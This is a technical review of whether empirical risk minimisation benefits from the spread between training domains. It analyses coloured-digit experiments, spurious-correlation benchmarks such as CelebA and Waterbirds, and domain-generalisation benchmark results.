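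When the training flip rate averages 0.30, the ideal pooled rule makes the same decisions as the invariant predictor, but its probabilities still depend on colour. It gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 87.5% if the colour agrees and 56% if it doesn't, whereas the invariant predictor gives 75% in both cases. In a test domain with a flip rate of 0.9, the pooled rule still gives that label 87.5% when the colour agrees, though the label is then correct only 25% of the time. The pooled rule's average log loss there is 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the invariant predictor and 0.69 for always giving each label 50%. These errors would affect only someone who used the probabilities, such as a doctor who relied on them to judge risk.

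### Why trained networks differ from the ideal rule

Zheng and Teng's ERM scored 49.5%, far below the predicted 75%. Part of the shortfall was unrelated to colour, because the greyscale model also fell about 10 points short of 75%. The network had not learned to classify images by shape well from 5,996 images with noisy labels.

Colour is also more useful to a network that reads shape badly. At an average flip rate of 0.30, colour matches the label 70% of the time in the pool, five points less than a perfect reading of shape. If a network's reading of shape matches the label 65% of the time, like the greyscale model's, colour predicts the label better, and the threshold for the average flip rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The network would probably still follow shape on clearly written digits and colour on the others, so its accuracy would be between 10% and 75%.

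The scores on the standard rates deviate in the other direction. ERM should score 10%, but it scored 28.3% for Zheng and Teng and 17.1% for Arjovsky and colleagues. Memorisation is a likely cause, because the ERM model of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% on its training data, while no rule can be right on more than 85% of new examples from the pooled distribution. A network that memorises some noisy labels from details of the digits will rely too much on those details in new images.

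Small samples do not always have this effect. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) used 4,851 training images, all of zeros and ones, from a single domain with a flip rate of 0.1. ERM scored 90% on held-out images from that domain and 10% when the colours were reversed, exactly as the rule predicts. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, and the weight on colour is twice the weight on shape, so the network was unlikely to mix the two cues.

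More data would therefore probably help ERM when the average is above the threshold, because the ideal rule then predicts from shape. Below the threshold, more data would bring ERM closer to predicting from colour alone. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' earlier finding that ERM did badly on the standard digits at every sample size up to 60,000.

### The test with recoloured images

Zheng and Teng also swapped red and green in the test images and measured how much accuracy changed. The swap would not affect the accuracy of a model that ignores colour. The table gives ERM's accuracy in percent before and after the swap.

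| Training rates | Test rate | Original colours | Swapped colours | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 83.6 | 28.9 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 28.3 | 84.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 43.6 | 32.7 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 76.7 | 27.2 |

The ordinary test scores already showed that ERM depended less on colour after training on flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5. Swapping the colours in a domain with a flip rate of 0.1 turns it into one with a rate of 0.9, and vice versa, so the accuracies after the swap are close to the original accuracies in the opposite domain.

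The swap can be used to estimate how many decisions depend on colour. Let $q$ be the share of images on which the prediction follows the colour, minus the share on which it goes against the colour. In a domain with flip rate $p$, swapping the colours lowers accuracy by

$$(1-2p)\,q .$$

A change of 54.7 points at $p=0.1$ means that $q$ is about 68%. On average, $q$ is about 70% for the model trained on 0.1 and 0.2, and about 37% for the model trained on 0.1 and 0.5, so colour still determined more than a third of the second model's answers. The small change of 3.7 points at a flip rate of 0.5 is not a sign of robustness, because the formula gives an expected change of zero there even for a model that uses only colour.

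Zheng and Teng tolerate a change of up to 25 points because 25% of the labels are noisy. Label noise doesn't justify this allowance, since a model that ignores colour gives the same answer before and after the swap, whether or not the label is right. Even with the allowance, ERM fails at test rates of 0.1 and 0.9 after training on the more widely separated domains.

### What the significance tests can show

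To check that the shift caused the improvement, Zheng and Teng trained ERM ten times, keeping the first domain's flip rate $v_1$ at 0.1 and raising the second's, $v_2$. As the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.55, accuracy in the unseen domain rose from 28% to 56%, while accuracy on data with a flip rate of 0.1 fell from 84% to 73%. They then fitted a linear regression of accuracy on $v_1$ and $v_2$. For the unseen domain, the coefficients were 1.79 for $v_1$ and 0.60 for $v_2$, both highly significant.

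The coefficient of $v_1$ does not measure an effect, because $v_1$ was always 0.1 and its term is therefore just an intercept of $1.79\times0.1=0.179$. Zheng and Teng nevertheless compare the $t$-values of the two coefficients and conclude that the second domain has the greater influence. They also call the second domain the "sole reason" for the lower accuracy at a rate of 0.1, but that domain's rate was the only one that varied.

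The regression cannot separate the gap from the average either. With $v_1$ fixed, the gap is $v_2-0.1$ and the average is $(v_2+0.1)/2$, so each determines the other. The same fitted line can be written in three ways:

$$\text{accuracy}=0.179+0.603\,v_2=0.239+0.603\times\text{gap}=0.118+1.206\times\text{average}.$$

All three fit the data equally well and give the same $p$-values for the slope. The tests rule out the hypothesis that accuracy is unrelated to the flip rates, but neither explanation makes that prediction.

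The clearest way to separate the effect of spread from that of the pooled distribution would be to compare training flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5 with rates of 0.3 and 0.3. Both pairs average 0.3, but the gap is 0.4 in the first and zero in the second. If spread helps ERM, the first pair should give better accuracy in the unseen domain. If only the pooled distribution matters, the accuracies should differ only by chance. An experimenter could use the same images for both pairs by shuffling them between the two domains. IRM should do better on the first pair, because it can't detect that colour is unreliable when both domains have the same flip rate.

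The result for ERM is almost certain in advance if training ignores the domain labels. The test would still be a useful check on real training code, which may use the labels indirectly, for instance by drawing equal numbers of images from each domain for every batch.

### Experiments that vary the gap or the average alone

Choe, Ham and Park (2020) had already run much of this comparison in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also state the threshold, noting that ERM does badly when the average flip rate is below the label noise of 0.25. In one experiment they trained on rates of 0.35 and 0.45, which are as far apart as the standard rates but have a much higher average. The table combines their results with others at the usual 25% label noise and a test rate of 0.9.

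| Experiment | Training rates | Gap | Average | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 17.1% |
| Choe and colleagues | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 19.6% |
| Choe and colleagues | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 28.5% |
| Choe and colleagues | 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 61.6% |
| Zheng and Teng | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 28.3% |
| Zheng and Teng | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 49.5% |

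Choe and colleagues kept the gap at 0.1 and raised the average from 0.15 to 0.40, which improved ERM's accuracy by 42 points. That is twice the improvement that Zheng and Teng attribute to a larger shift. But ERM scored 10 points below the greyscale model's 71.6%, so it was still using colour.

A pool can also have a high average flip rate without being divided into domains. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) used five training sets with 20% label noise, each with a single overall flip rate between 0.1 and 0.3. ERM did better in the test domain as that rate rose. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) likewise found that test accuracy on coloured digits fell as the spurious correlation in the training set strengthened.

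*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) notes that adding a large amount of data without the spurious correlation breaks the correlation that the other data introduce. Zheng and Teng's second training domain, with its flip rate of 0.5, dilutes the correlation in this way.

Choe and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, widening the gap while holding the average at 0.2. At that average, the ideal pooled rule follows colour whatever the gap. IRM beat ERM as soon as the gap was above zero, did better than chance from a gap of 0.05, and came close to the greyscale model's 70.6% at larger gaps. So IRM benefits from a wider gap even when the average stays the same, as the theory of methods with domain labels predicts.

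*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* takes this further by changing only how the data are divided. The training set pools images with colour-flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. For IRM, the experimenters put every image whose colour matched its label in one domain and all the others in a second, which gives flip rates of 0 and 1 and an infinite KL divergence. IRM then scored 75.2% at a test flip rate of 0.9, close to the ceiling of 80%. ERM, trained on the same images, scored only 21.7%, so the extreme division did not help it.

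Choe and colleagues also varied how much the label noise differed between domains, by up to 50 percentage points, while keeping the average noise at 25% and the flip rates at 0.1 and 0.2. At the largest difference, one domain has no label noise and shape does not predict the label in the other, so the KL divergence is infinite in one direction. ERM relied on colour at every setting. This is weaker evidence against Zheng and Teng because the relation between shape and label is no longer invariant, but it is another case where a large shift did not help ERM.

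A larger shift between training domains can hurt IRM if it includes a difference in label proportions. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the two standard training domains are quite similar and have the same proportions of each label. IRM's accuracy fell when the experimenters gradually made these proportions differ as well. A network can then satisfy IRM's penalty more easily by learning features that reveal which domain an image came from.

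In slides about their study, Choe and colleagues say that if the training examples are diverse enough, ERM "could work just as well" as IRM. This resembles Zheng and Teng's thesis but differs from it, because pooled examples can be diverse even when the domains don't differ. For example, a pool in which many digits have the wrong colour is diverse even if every domain has the same flip rate.

### Digits without label noise

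The threshold is at 0.25 only because 25% of the labels are wrong. The ideal pooled rule uses colour when the average flip rate is below the label noise. Without label noise, it uses shape at any average flip rate above zero, so spread across the training domains is unnecessary.

Choe and colleagues tested this without label noise, using the standard colour-flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. ERM's accuracy in the test domain was 92.7%, compared with 19.6% when the labels were noisy. It also beat IRM, which scored 91.0% after training for 20 times as many steps. The flip rates had the same gap and average as in the standard dataset, so neither can explain the improvement. The greyscale model scored 97.9%, so ERM still used colour a little, as Nagarajan and colleagues would predict for a network trained on finite data.

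### Zhou and colleagues' diversity experiments

The most recent evidence that diversity helps ERM comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared low- and high-diversity settings on coloured digits and two other image datasets. They report accuracy in the worst group, where a group is all the images that share a label and a spurious feature, such as images with one label in one colour. On digits, the training domains have equal flip rates in the low-diversity setting and flip rates 0.8 apart in the high-diversity setting.

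| Dataset | Method | Worst group, low diversity | Worst group, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Coloured digits | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | Group-robust training | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | Group-robust training | 79% | 87% |

On coloured digits, ERM gained 22 points and IRM 23. ERM's gain would contradict the mixture argument if the average flip rate were the same in both settings, but Zhou and colleagues report only the gaps between flip rates, not the rates themselves, in the main text and the appendix.

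However, the average flip rate almost certainly changed. Flip rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rates that differ by 0.8 must average between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes colour nearly useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. In the low-diversity setting, ERM was right on 82% of test images overall but only 54% in the worst group, so it probably relied on colour. It would have had little reason to do so if the average flip rate had been near 0.5. The high-diversity setting therefore seems to have made colour less predictive in the pooled data as well as widening the gap between flip rates. With more than two training domains, the average could fall in a wider range, so the flip rates would be needed to confirm this.

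There are two other reasons for caution. Their greyscale model reached 93% accuracy, which is impossible if 25% of the test labels are wrong, so these digits are easier than the standard ones. IRM also beat ERM by 7 points when the gap between training domains was zero. Identical domains contain no information about which feature is spurious, so the advantage must come from something else, such as how strongly the penalty restrains the network.

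Without label noise, ERM's remaining problem should be limited data, and the results fit this. With 500 training images and a gap of 0.4, ERM was 13 points behind the greyscale model. With 2,000 images at the same gap, it was only 3 points behind.

### Hair colour and bird backgrounds

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is whether the person is male. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. *Group-robust training* (GroupDRO) minimises the error in the worst group, so it requires a group label for each training image.

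For these datasets, Zhou and colleagues varied the spurious bias that all training domains share, not the differences between domains. The shared bias is 0.9 in the "low diversity" setting and 0 in the "high diversity" setting. They describe it as an operational proxy, distinct from their formal measure of separation. Lowering it reduces the average strength of the shortcut, so ERM's gains of 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds are expected from the pooled distribution, because a network has little to gain from the background when the pool has no bias.

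The three methods also performed much more similarly when the bias was low. On Waterbirds, group-robust training beat ERM by 11 points at high bias and by 3 at low bias. ERM nearly matches the specialised methods at low bias because the shortcut has mostly disappeared from the training data, so there is less need for domain labels to find it.

Results for ERM on CelebA depend heavily on how the experimenters prepare the data and train the network, so a worst-group score from one study is a poor baseline for another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 40.4% in the worst group, far below the 76% that Zhou and colleagues found even at a bias of 0.9.

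The division into domains can also be arbitrary, as in Waterbirds, whose standard training set has 4,795 images and no natural domains. In *GRIT*, the methods that need domain labels use the background as the domain, so the spurious feature is constant within each domain. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* instead puts birds on their usual background in one domain and birds on the other background in the second. With this division, IRM recognised 83.2% of waterbirds on land, the hardest group, while ERM recognised 72.8%. ERM would have trained on the same pool of images under either division, or with none.

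## Evidence from ordinary multi-domain datasets

Zheng and Teng tested their thesis only on simulated regressions and artificially coloured digits, but they offer it as an explanation for why ERM has done well on ordinary datasets, such as photographs and sensor readings. If they are right, ERM should be more accurate when natural training domains differ more, and that accuracy should come from features whose relation to the label is stable.

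### The benchmark record

Before DomainBed, researchers tested their methods with different datasets, networks and rules for choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate. DomainBed keeps these the same for every method. It trains each method on all but one of a dataset's domains, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM had a higher average accuracy under this protocol than the best earlier results, even when they picked the strongest competitor for each dataset. On rotated digits, for example, ERM averaged 98.0% and an earlier method called DIVA averaged 97.2%.

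Some methods have since outperformed empirical risk minimisation by a few percentage points. The table gives accuracies in percent from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026). OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles, Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and DomainNet is a larger collection of images in several styles. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are pre-trained image networks.

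| Method | Network | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 60.8 |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

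CORAL and Fishr use domain labels. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the learned features similar across domains, and Fishr does the same for the variances of the gradients. One scored below ERM and the other scored one point above it. SAGM did better than either by favouring solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, MESSI, aligns features only between selected domains.

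Napoli and Borin ran 410,400 experiments on smartphone activity recognition, comparing ERM with twelve other training objectives on four kinds of network. They tested the models on recordings from a new dataset or from a new position on the body. When results were averaged over the networks, no alternative beat ERM significantly in either test, and several did significantly worse on new datasets. The strongest alternative on new datasets was ERM++, a refined version of ERM that, among other changes, averages the network's parameters. Its 0.8-point gain over ERM could be due to chance.

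Changing the network as well as the objective did help. The best combinations reached 70.5% accuracy on new datasets and 52.5% on new positions, 2.9 and 4.9 points above plain ERM. A tie between objectives therefore doesn't mean that ERM was close to the best possible accuracy.

In medical imaging, ERM sometimes performs much worse than other methods. Diaz and colleagues compared methods for outlining anatomy in 3D scans, scoring each outline from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. On prostate scans from new sites, ERM scored 83.0 and a method that trains on randomly filtered images scored 84.1. On one dataset where the type of scan changed, ERM scored 24.6 and the other method scored 37.6.

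All these studies measure only accuracy on unseen domains, which is the weakest of the three senses of "match". Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) object in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that standard evaluations don't show which factors cause poor performance.

### The effect of pre-training

Another possible reason for ERM's good results is that most of the image networks were pre-trained on a large collection of other pictures. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) asks whether recent benchmark gains come from better methods or from stronger pre-training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that PACS and VLCS, a similar collection of photographs, are too small for training a network from scratch. It also warns that pre-trained weights can leak information about the test domain.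 For example, when DomainBed holds out the photographs in PACS, they are not really a new domain for a network pre-trained on a million photographs.

The two ERM rows in the table differ only in the pre-trained network. Switching from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S raised accuracy by 5.6 points on OfficeHome and lowered it by 5.2 on Terra Incognita. The training domains were the same, so their spread can't explain either change. Both changes are larger than the differences between ERM and the methods that use domain labels when all of them use ResNet-50.

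### Distance between domains and accuracy

A classical theory relates the error on a test domain $T$ to the distance between $T$ and the training data $S$. For a classifier $h$, it gives the bound

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors on the two distributions. The distance $d$ depends on how well a classifier can tell inputs from $S$ and $T$ apart, using the features the network has learned. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both.

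Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, checked this theory on about 12,000 networks trained by ERM on rotated digits, VLCS and PACS. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each set of training domains, then measured the rank correlation between various quantities and the networks' test error, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

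Test error had a correlation of 0.71 with error on held-out data from the training domains, but only about 0.15 with the distance measures from the theory. Adding $\lambda$ made the bound more informative, but computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the test domain, which a learner doesn't have. The uncertainty of the network's predictions on unlabelled test images had a correlation of 0.73 with test error, about the same as held-out error.

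Distance between domains can be a poor guide because two domains may be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the task. A classifier can separate photographs from sketches almost perfectly, but the outline of a dog may still distinguish it from a horse in both. Vedantam and colleagues found that ERM's features usually left training and test domains distinguishable, even though a single classifier could have worked well on both.

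This result counts against the idea that ERM succeeds by making the domains look alike. It doesn't test Zheng and Teng's thesis, because Vedantam and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each combination of training and test domains. Within each comparison, only the networks differed, and the spread between the training domains stayed the same.

Their rotated-digit results do show that the choice of test domain matters. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees were more accurate on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones, which are further from the training range. The training spread was the same in both cases.

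Napoli and Borin measured the distances between domains directly, by training a simple classifier to tell which of two domains a recording came from. They converted the classifier's accuracy $a$ into a score of $2a-1$, which is 0 when the domains are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly separable. The table compares the average score over all pairs of domains with ERM's accuracy.

| Test domain | Training domains | Average separability | ERM accuracy |
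|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 5 | 0.81 | about 68% |
| New body position | 3 | 0.91 | about 48% |

ERM did worse where the domains were further apart, contrary to a simple reading of the thesis. But this is weak evidence against the thesis, because the tests on new positions also had fewer training domains, and the test domain was probably further from them. The score is also computed without the labels, so it can't be used to tell whether any feature's relation to the activity changed.

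### New kinds of input and changed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of difference between training and test data. *Diversity shift* comes from features that appear in only one of them, such as an artistic style absent from training. *Correlation shift* comes from features that appear in both but relate differently to the label in each. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

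Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of the features $z$ that don't determine the label. Let $\mathcal S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur under only one distribution, and $\mathcal T$ those that occur under both. Then

$$D_{\rm div}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\rm cor}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1. If the training data contain only photographs and the test data only sketches, the diversity shift in style is 1. Now suppose the training and test data each contain as many cows as camels, and 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass in the training data. If these percentages are swapped in the test data, the correlation shift is 0.8.

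Ye and colleagues estimated both shifts for a range of datasets and compared ERM with 15 other methods. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles in different settings, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM | IRM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
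| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 74.3 |

Some of the estimates are rough. The value of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has a standard error of 0.80. The last column also favours the alternatives, because it takes the best of 15 results on each dataset.

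Ye and colleagues scored each method by whether its accuracy on each dataset was above, below or within ERM's margin of error. No method scored higher than ERM on both groups of datasets. On the datasets with correlation shift, IRM's average accuracy was 73.0% and ERM's was 63.1%, but the whole difference comes from the coloured digits. On CelebA and NICO alone, the two averages are within half a point.

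These shifts are between training and test data, not between training domains. Ye and colleagues caution that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how difficult a dataset is. The table therefore can't show whether more spread across training domains helps or harms ERM. But the way they built CelebA and NICO is relevant to whether ERM needs a large spread.

In this version of NICO, 2.4% of the training pictures in the first domain and 4.9% in the second go against the usual pairing of label and setting, for example by showing an animal on a beach instead of on grass. The KL divergence between the two domains' joint distributions of label and setting is about 0.01. In the test domain, 90% of the pictures go against the usual pairing, so a classifier that used only the setting would be 10% accurate.

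ERM scored 72.1%, so it must have relied heavily on the animals and vehicles themselves, even though the training domains were almost identical in this respect. Ye and colleagues trained the NICO networks from scratch, so pre-training did not contribute. The labels probably helped, because the object alone determines the label, as with the coloured digits without label noise. The ideal rule for the pooled data therefore does not need the background.

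Ye and colleagues gave ERM some help by choosing its hyperparameters on a validation set with equal numbers of animals and vehicles in every setting. For CelebA, they used validation data resembling the test domain. The training domains in CelebA were also similar, with men making up 3.8% of the blond people in one and 7.6% in the other. Such similar domains provided little evidence that the spurious feature was unreliable, which may be why IRM didn't beat ERM on either dataset.

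Ye and colleagues trained networks on a single domain, the large photograph collection ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same kinds of object. ERM scored 32.4%, while the three alternatives they tried scored between 28.3% and 31.9%. ERM can therefore match or beat other methods even without differences between training domains, although this result again concerns only accuracy.

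### Benchmarks on which shortcuts still work

A model that uses a shortcut can beat an invariant one if the shortcut still works in the test domain. Suppose an animal's shape is clear in 80% of pictures, and the background matches the label 90% of the time in training, whether or not the shape is clear. A model that ignores the background identifies every clear animal and guesses half of the others correctly, so it scores 90%. A model that falls back on the background when the shape is unclear scores 98%.

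In a test domain where the background matches the label only 70% of the time, the second model, which uses the background as a shortcut, scores 94% and the first scores 90%. The second model does worse than the first only when the match falls below 50%. At 10%, it scores 82%. The model with the shortcut can therefore score higher on a benchmark even when the correlation is weaker at test time.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the test domain, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. They derive conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when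 these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the pattern, so they conclude that ERM's high scores on these datasets are not evidence that it is robust to spurious correlations.

An earlier related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a benchmark to reward causal features. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the test domain or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Weakening can be enough if, unlike in the example above, the background can override a clear shape in the model's prediction.

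Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. It could score well on images from another hospital that also treats patients before taking the X-ray, but miss the condition in patients who do not yet have a tube.

The way the datasets were built also supports this explanation. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from the coloured digits, DomainBed's datasets contain no explicitly created spurious correlations. It adds that the satellite image dataset WILDS-FMoW has different label proportions in African and non-African regions, but tests on images from later years instead of reversing this relation. Ye and colleagues' estimates also showed no correlation shift in PACS, OfficeHome or Terra Incognita.

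When researchers add a strong spurious correlation to real data, ERM's advantage can disappear. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added one to medical data and reversed it in the test domain. Alternatives to ERM were significantly better only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM did worse than chance. Even then, the alternatives were far less accurate than ERM was on data without the added correlation.

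Averaging over a test set can also hide the harm a shortcut does. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of similar examples on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did *worse*. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set, although the overall results had shown accuracy on the line. A good average is therefore weak evidence of invariance, though this doesn't mean that ERM failed on most of the examples in those groups.

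### Do pooled models choose causal features?

The features a model uses are more direct evidence than its accuracy, and they are easiest to check in tables of named variables. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses six such datasets, each with two domains, and Nastl and Hardt's 2024 lists of known causes of the label. It compares an ordinary set covering machine, which builds a simple rule from a few features, with a version that uses the domain labels to look for invariance.

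When each method could choose ten features, the invariant version found more of the known causes than the ordinary version on four of the six datasets, and the same number on one. The invariant version beat random selection on four datasets, and the ordinary version beat it on only two. These results bear on the strictest sense of "match", because a model that leaves out the causes can't have the same coefficients as one built on them. However, the test covers one type of model, and a feature that isn't a known cause may still have a stable relation to the label.

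Diaz and colleagues prove that if unstable features contain extra information about the label in every domain, the best predictor that uses both stable and unstable features has a lower loss in each domain than the best predictor that uses only stable ones. But a predictor can gain the full benefit only if it accounts for how the unstable features relate to the label in the domain at hand. In their experiments, training on approximately stable features alone was no better than training on ordinary images with extensive augmentation (random changes to the training images). An invariant predictor may therefore have no advantage on a particular benchmark, even if it would be safer elsewhere.

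### More diversity with the same amount of data

Adding domains usually adds data, so a fair test of diversity has to keep the size of the training set constant. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) does this for object recognition. It trains networks on some combinations of object category and viewpoint and tests them on others, such as a car seen from behind when the training images show cars only from other angles. With the number of images fixed, training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the unseen ones but reduced accuracy on new images of the combinations seen in training.

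Both changes fit the earlier account of how ERM benefits from diversity. Suppose there are four categories and four viewpoints, all equally common. If each category appears only from its own viewpoint, a model can predict the category perfectly from the viewpoint. If each category appears from two viewpoints in a balanced design, that prediction is right half the time. With all four viewpoints, it is right a quarter of the time, which is chance. More combinations therefore make the shortcut less useful and the training task harder.

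This is good evidence that diversity in the pooled data can help on unseen inputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the spread between domains, because ERM trains on the same images however they are divided into domains. The result also concerns only accuracy, and a network may generalise to new viewpoints without ignoring viewpoint entirely.

More diversity can also make ERM look better by lowering the accuracy of competing methods. Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training domains on rotated and coloured digits while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell, ending 2.6 points below its peak with a weak alignment penalty and 7.9 points below with the strongest.

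They explain the fall by the number of constraints. Each new domain adds pairs of domains whose features the method must make similar, so it may discard features that are useful in only some domains. Colour, for instance, can help to recognise animals in photographs and cartoons but not in black-and-white sketches. On PACS, their network reached an accuracy of 89.1% without alignment and 87.1% when all the domains were aligned. Aligning only the pairs that the network selected gave 89.0%. The full method, which also encourages the network to divide the images evenly and decisively among its specialised parts, reached 90.9%. If ERM catches up with a method like CORAL as domains become more varied, the reason may be that alignment reduces accuracy more, not that ERM has become more invariant.

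### What a test on natural data would require

None of these studies tests Zheng and Teng's thesis on natural data, because none varies the spread between training domains while controlling for the other explanations. The smartphone recordings could provide such a test. One model could learn from waist recordings in two datasets, and another from waist and shin recordings in the same dataset. Napoli and Borin found that a change of body position separates recordings more than a change of dataset does, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.78. The second model would therefore probably have the larger training spread.

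Both models would have to be trained on the same number of recordings, with the same mix of activities, and tested on the same unseen domain. The experimenters would also have to check that neither training set was more similar to the test domain. Otherwise, shin recordings might help with a phone on the thigh simply because both are on the leg. Repeating the comparison with many sets of domains would reduce the effect of such coincidences.

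Accuracy alone would not show that the second model was more invariant. The experimenters would also need to change features that should not matter, such as the phone's orientation, while keeping the activity the same. If a larger spread across training domains brought ERM closer to an invariant predictor, the second model's predictions should change less often than the first's.
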